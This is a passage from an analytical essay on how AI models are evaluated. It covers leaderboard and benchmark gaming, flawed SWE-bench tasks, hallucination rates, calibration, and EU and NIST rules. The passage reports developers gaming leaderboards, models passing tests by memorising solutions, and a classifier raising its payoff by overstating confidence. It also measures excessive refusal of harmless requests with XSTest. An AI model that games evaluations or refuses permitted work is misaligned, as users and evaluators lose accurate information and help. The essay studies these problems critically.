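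Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all the data from the arena, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. A company can use this data to train its models to give answers that voters like. The arena's operators replied that their pre-release testing policy was public and open to every developer, and that votes cast after release correct a score that was high by luck. They also disputed some of the figures.

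The reply answers the problem of luck well if the company releases the version it tested. In April 2025, Meta advertised the score of an experimental Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

SWE-bench Verified, which gives models real bug reports and checks their repairs with the project's own tests, failed for different reasons. Ganhotra describes three that OpenAI gave when it retired the benchmark in February 2026. Some tests rejected correct repairs because of a detail, such as a function name, that the task never mentioned. Others checked for behaviour the task hadn't asked for. The tasks were also public, so models could have seen the solutions in training.

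OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in July after an audit found that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. By then, the top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the best model solved every sound task, it must have passed about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required, submitted bad repairs that the tests accepted, or memorised the solutions. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their 2026 launches and kept quoting the scores.

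Artificial Analysis has responded by keeping more questions secret. In September, it gave greater weight to held-out tests "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and 60% of version 5 relies on private tests or on answers that developers cannot see. This makes cheating harder, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for faulty questions, which conflicts with Ganhotra's demand for public audits. Mistakes do occur. In March, the AA-Omniscience page listed Claude 4.1 Opus in first place with a hallucination rate of 0%, although the company had measured 48% in November. A data error is the most likely explanation.

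### Would trust measures be harder to game?

Leaked questions affect accuracy and the hallucination rate differently. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right and 25% wrong, and abstains on the rest. It then memorises the answers to a random tenth of the test:

| Measure | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 55% |
| Wrong | 25% | 22.5% |
| Abstained | 25% | 22.5% |
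| Net score | 25 | 32.5 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |

The leak raises accuracy and the net score but doesn't change the hallucination rate, because it removes the same proportion of wrong answers as of abstentions. The hallucination rate is therefore more robust to the leak than accuracy is.

The weakness of the hallucination rate is that a model can improve it by refusing to answer. The live page lists the lowest rates as 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters and is small enough for a phone. In September, an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. Models of this size can answer few questions correctly. Two of LFM3's predecessors, with 1.2 and 2.6 billion parameters, got 4% and 5% of the original questions right. If LFM3-1.7B gets 5% right, a hallucination rate of 8% means that it answers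 8% of the other 95% incorrectly, or 7.6% of all the questions. It would then give more wrong answers than right ones despite having one of the lowest hallucination rates listed.

Gemini 4 Argon is a more serious competitor. Claude Opus 5.5 led the test in October with a net score of 48, so Argon cannot have scored higher than that. If Argon's hallucination rate was already 4% then, it got at most about 51% of the questions right and only about 2% wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 gets far more right, but also about six times as many wrong. Even with 51% accuracy, Argon would be the better choice only for a user who would give up about three right answers to avoid one wrong one. Some users in law or medicine would, and for them the net score ranks the wrong model first, because it subtracts only one point for each wrong answer.

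Excessive refusal is also a problem in safety tests. Röttger and colleagues (2024) wrote XSTest, which includes 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Llama 2, with the instructions Meta originally recommended, fully refused more than a third of them. The comparison by Desai and colleagues showed that tests with only harmful requests can reward models for refusing too much.

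Other measures have shortcuts too. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, for example, but such shortcuts usually lower accuracy. A model that refuses every question has very low accuracy, and memorising leaked answers does not improve the hallucination rate, so gaming both measures is harder than gaming one. It is therefore better for a leaderboard to publish trust measures together with accuracy than to rank models by hallucination rate or refusal rate alone.

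### Legal requirements and official frameworks

Governments can put pressure on developers who don't care about rankings. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. Systems must also cope with errors and faults and resist attempts to manipulate them. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

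The Act is thus much broader than an accuracy leaderboard, but also vaguer. It sets no minimum scores, and Article 15 mentions neither calibration nor abstention. The European Commission is supposed to encourage suitable benchmarks, but Eriksson and colleagues warn about this kind of reliance on test scores. A developer could meet the duty to declare accuracy with the number it already advertises, although regulators could decide that this is not appropriate for, say, a system that screens job applicants.

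These duties have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of products already under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Companies may be preparing, but the delay gives them a reason to wait, particularly while the technical standards that would define "appropriate" are unfinished.

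In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, and counts accuracy and robustness as parts of them. It warns that the characteristics can conflict and leaves organisations to decide how to balance them in each use. That is sensible advice for a bank or hospital, but it gives a model developer no target to train towards, and the framework is voluntary. It is more likely to affect developers if their customers write its characteristics into contracts. A hospital could set a maximum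 rate of wrong answers on its own questions and a minimum share of questions answered, so that a supplier would lose the sale if its model guessed or refused too often.

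## Whether users gain more from accuracy or from knowing when to rely on a model

A hospital that writes such a contract has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for a model whose confidence shows where its mistakes are. That depends on how much harm an unnoticed mistake does, how much effort a check takes, and whether anyone does the checking.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a user has 100 cases and loses 10 points for each undetected error and 1 point for each check. A check always finds the right answer. One model is right in 90 cases, but its confidence doesn't indicate which ones. The user loses 100 points either by checking nothing and missing ten errors or by checking all 100 cases. Checking half the cases at random also loses 100 points on average, 50 for the checks and 50 for the five errors that remain.

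Another model is right in only 85 of 100 cases, but it flags 20 cases as doubtful, and these include all 15 errors. If checking a case costs 1 and an uncaught error costs 10, the user pays 20 to check the flagged cases. A model without flags costs less only if it makes fewer than two errors, which means an accuracy above 98%. The best models reached only about 98% on a single try, even on the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues set.

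A check pays when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a check

which here means whenever the chance of error is above 10%. (Error penalties in scoring lead to the same kind of threshold, with abstaining in place of checking.) Every answer from the 90% model sits exactly on this line, so it makes no difference what the user does.

The example assumes that all errors cost the same, that checks never fail, and that the user checks every flagged case and no others. Its most generous assumption is about the flags. They amount to a discrimination score of 0.97, whereas the published scores that Yona and colleagues reviewed lie mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Weaker flags on the same 85% model save much less:

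| Errors flagged (of 15) | Right answers flagged (of 85) | Discrimination | Cost of checking only flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 0.97 | 20 |
| 12 | 17 | 0.80 | 59 |
| 9 | 17 | 0.70 | 86 |
| 6 | 17 | 0.60 | 113 |

At 0.60, the user would do better to ignore the flags and check everything, at a cost of 100. At 0.80, the flags are still worth more than five points of accuracy, but only within a range of error costs. If an error costs less than about four checks, the 90% model has the lower total cost. If an error costs more than about 24 checks, the three errors that the flags miss cost too much, and the user has to check everything with either model. Imperfect flags therefore help least where errors cost the most, as they can in hospitals.

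### Training a classifier to be a good teammate

The best-ranked tennis player is not necessarily the best doubles partner. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, asked whether developers should therefore train models for teamwork directly. In their simulation, a person sees a recommendation with a stated confidence and either accepts it or solves the task alone. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one loses *β*, and solving the task costs *λ*. If a person working alone is right with probability *a*, accepting pays when

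stated confidence ≥ *a* − *λ* ÷ (1 + *β*)

In the example of the 100 cases, a right outcome is worth 10 more than a wrong one and checking subtracts 1, so the threshold is 1 − 1 ÷ 10, or 90%.

Bansal and colleagues used two artificial datasets and four real ones, of which two concern credit decisions, one reoffending and one deaths in hospital. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, once in the usual way and once to maximise the team's expected payoff. In the main experiment, a correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. A person working alone was always right, but the effort reduced the payoff by 0.5. A person who ignored the model would therefore earn 0.5, and the threshold for relying on the model was 75% confidence.

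These are the results for logistic regression on five of the datasets, before and after the change in training:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial example | 85.8%, 69.3% | 0.524, 0.626 | 0.593, 0.654 |
| Hospital deaths | 88.1%, 87.7% | 0.694, 0.760 | 0.800, 0.765 |
| German credit | 75.4%, 73.9% | 0.529, 0.529 | 0.594, 0.575 |
| FICO credit | 72.9%, 48.2% | 0.487, 0.500 | 0.575, 0.500 |
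| Reoffending | 66.9%, 49.9% | 0.485, 0.500 | 0.520, 0.500 |

The artificial example shows that a much less accurate model can make a better teammate, but Bansal and colleagues designed that dataset to illustrate the point. Across all the datasets and both kinds of classifier, the expected payoff rose in ten of twelve cases, while the actual payoff fell in all eight cases with real data. On the FICO data, the classifier had learned to give only uncertain predictions, so the simulated person never used them and the actual payoff was exactly 0.5, compared with 0.575 for the ordinary classifier.

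Bansal and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a known problem in machine learning, that improving one measure of performance often fails to improve another. Their formula for expected payoff probably contributes, because it bases credit on the model's stated confidence instead of how often the model is right. A classifier can therefore raise its expected payoff by overstating its confidence, just as it can raise its NetTrustScore.

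The researchers cut each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the best actual payoff. This raised the payoff by 0.005 on hospital deaths and 0.007 on reoffending, but lowered it slightly on the two credit datasets. The most accurate model is therefore not necessarily the one that helps a user most, but the results on real datasets give little reason to expect a large difference. The simulated user also always fully trusts the model's stated confidence, which real people may not do.

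### What people read into an answer

Chatbots seldom display a numerical confidence, so users judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well this works with 301 participants in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the main comparison, 122 of them read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which the participants could not see:

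| Model and questions | Model's accuracy | Discrimination, model's confidence | Discrimination, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had a fairly useful signal of doubt, but their answers conveyed very little of it to readers. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. Accuracy was low partly because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the figures don't show how often these models are wrong in ordinary use. All three models are also now old.

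The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and in stated certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". They trusted the hesitant versions less. They also trusted longer explanations more, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of certainty. A developer who makes answers longer may therefore raise trust without giving users any better reason for it.

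Steyvers and colleagues then selected from the existing data only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the model's actual accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but no participant used a model whose hedges were consistently informative. People might learn to rely on such hedges more, or grow tired of them.

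The matched wording did not improve decisions. On the exam questions, participants gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, which was reasonable, since people without specialist knowledge had scored only 35% on similar questions in earlier research. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, announced that such changes could help users distinguish fact from fiction. The experiment supports this for people's estimates but not for the answers they chose.

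A warning has little value unless the user can do better than guess again, for example by looking up the answer or asking an expert. In the cost example, if a check finds the right answer only a third of the time, checking the 20 flagged cases costs 20 and leaves about 13 errors. The total cost is then roughly 153, compared with 150 for ignoring the flags.

### Warnings that people ignore

Even perfect flags are useful only if people act on them. If the user in the example checks a share *x* of the flagged cases, the cost is

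20*x* + 150(1 − *x*)

which is below 100 only if *x* is above about 38%. A user who skips most of the warnings may therefore be better off with the more accurate model.

Users may also not want the warnings. Yona and colleagues consider the objection that people prefer decisive answers and see constant hedging as incompetence, which would give developers a commercial reason to leave it out. They offer two replies, though neither shows that users would act on the warnings. They say a model can mark its doubt about one detail, such as a date or a line of code, without making the whole answer tentative. They also want models to convey why they are uncertain, since an ambiguous question calls for a different response from a fact the model fails to recall.

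Accuracy can make people less careful. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people who trust AI more are less likely to catch costly mistakes. Suppose people check 80% of the answers from a 90% accurate model, but only 25% of those from a 96% accurate one. They miss two errors in 100 cases with the weaker model and three with the stronger one. If a missed error is as bad for the user as ten checks, the user still gains, because the total burden falls from the equivalent of 100 checks to 55. But anyone who receives the finished work gets more errors than before. These checking rates are invented, and a news article's warning is much weaker evidence than an experiment. But the possibility is a reason to measure both the model's errors and those that remain after people have used it.

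People can also learn for themselves when to rely on a system. Bansal and colleagues suggest that Tesla drivers may learn when to override Autopilot based on the road, the weather and sun glare. Drivers can learn this only if Autopilot's failures follow a pattern they can recognise, and a software update can make what they have learned obsolete.

### Answers that change from day to day

Someone who asks a chatbot a question once cannot tell whether it would have answered differently the day before. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing this in 2026 by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. The first report from this benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October and covers ten weeks. Staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, with topics ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They judged whether answers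 were accurate, up to date, balanced and consistent over time, and whether the chatbots communicated uncertainty and credited good sources.

Full Fact found that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive subjects. The chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Full Fact also found recurring errors that a reader would have trouble noticing. Chatbots presented outdated policies and figures as current, and several described rules that apply in one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all of them.

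Asking a chatbot the same question again on another day exposes some errors but not others. If the chatbot gives the right answer on nine days out of ten, and the days are independent, two attempts will disagree 18% of the time and both be wrong only 1% of the time. Disagreement warns users of a possible error, and they can notice it without access to the model's internal confidence. But a chatbot that relies on last year's benefit rules may give the same wrong answer every day, and a user who asks twice will trust it more.

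The report used only 22 questions, so it is better evidence of what kinds of error occur than of how often. In August, Full Fact (2026) also reported that several models had given it misinformation about false claims, both before and after its fact checkers had written about them. The Open Data Institute found high levels of inconsistency in answers about British public services. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that, at the launch of that research, Full Fact's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, argued that evaluators should judge trustworthiness from the user's point of view.

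### Reviewed work and unattended agents

The value of a warning also depends on who is there to receive it. With the costs from the first example, the two models compare as follows:

| Arrangement | 90% accurate, no flags | 85% accurate, flags all its errors |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks every case | 100 | 100 |
| A person checks only flagged cases | 100 | 20 |
| Nobody checks, and the agent completes everything | 100 | 150 |
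| Nobody checks, but the agent stops on flagged cases, at a cost of 3 each | 100 | 60 |

A person who reviews every output can tolerate unpredictable errors because the review catches them. Flags save this person no work, and accuracy matters more if mistakes take time to fix. If fixing each mistake adds a further 2, the totals in the first row become 120 and 130. However, reviewing everything is tedious. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the work of verifying answers, was the most common concern about AI.

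An unattended agent has no reviewer to catch its errors. Its confidence helps only if the agent uses it to stop, ask or choose a safer action, and it must do this before taking any action that cannot be undone. Rabanser and colleagues argue that predictable failures are better than rarer ones that nobody can foresee. In the example, this holds if the penalty for stopping is less than 5 per case. The more realistic flags catch 12 of the 15 errors and also stop the agent on 17 cases it would have got right. With a penalty of 3 for each of the 29 stops and 10 for each of the 3 missed errors, the total is 117. The more accurate agent is then better, even though its errors come without warning.

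Current agents may not have flags that good. On the airline tasks in the agent reliability study, setting aside low-confidence results helped most agents no more than setting aside results at random. A company using these agents has more to gain from higher accuracy, or from having a person approve risky actions, than from acting on the agents' low-confidence flags.

Yona and colleagues argue that an agent's doubts about what it knows matter more when it can search the web, because it has to judge when its own knowledge is enough, when to search, and what to believe if a source contradicts it. Most benchmarks score only the final answer, so an agent that trusts every source does well as long as the sources are good. Yona and colleagues recommend tests that also deduct points when an agent searches for facts it already knows or accepts a source that conflicts with them, even if its final answer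 is right.
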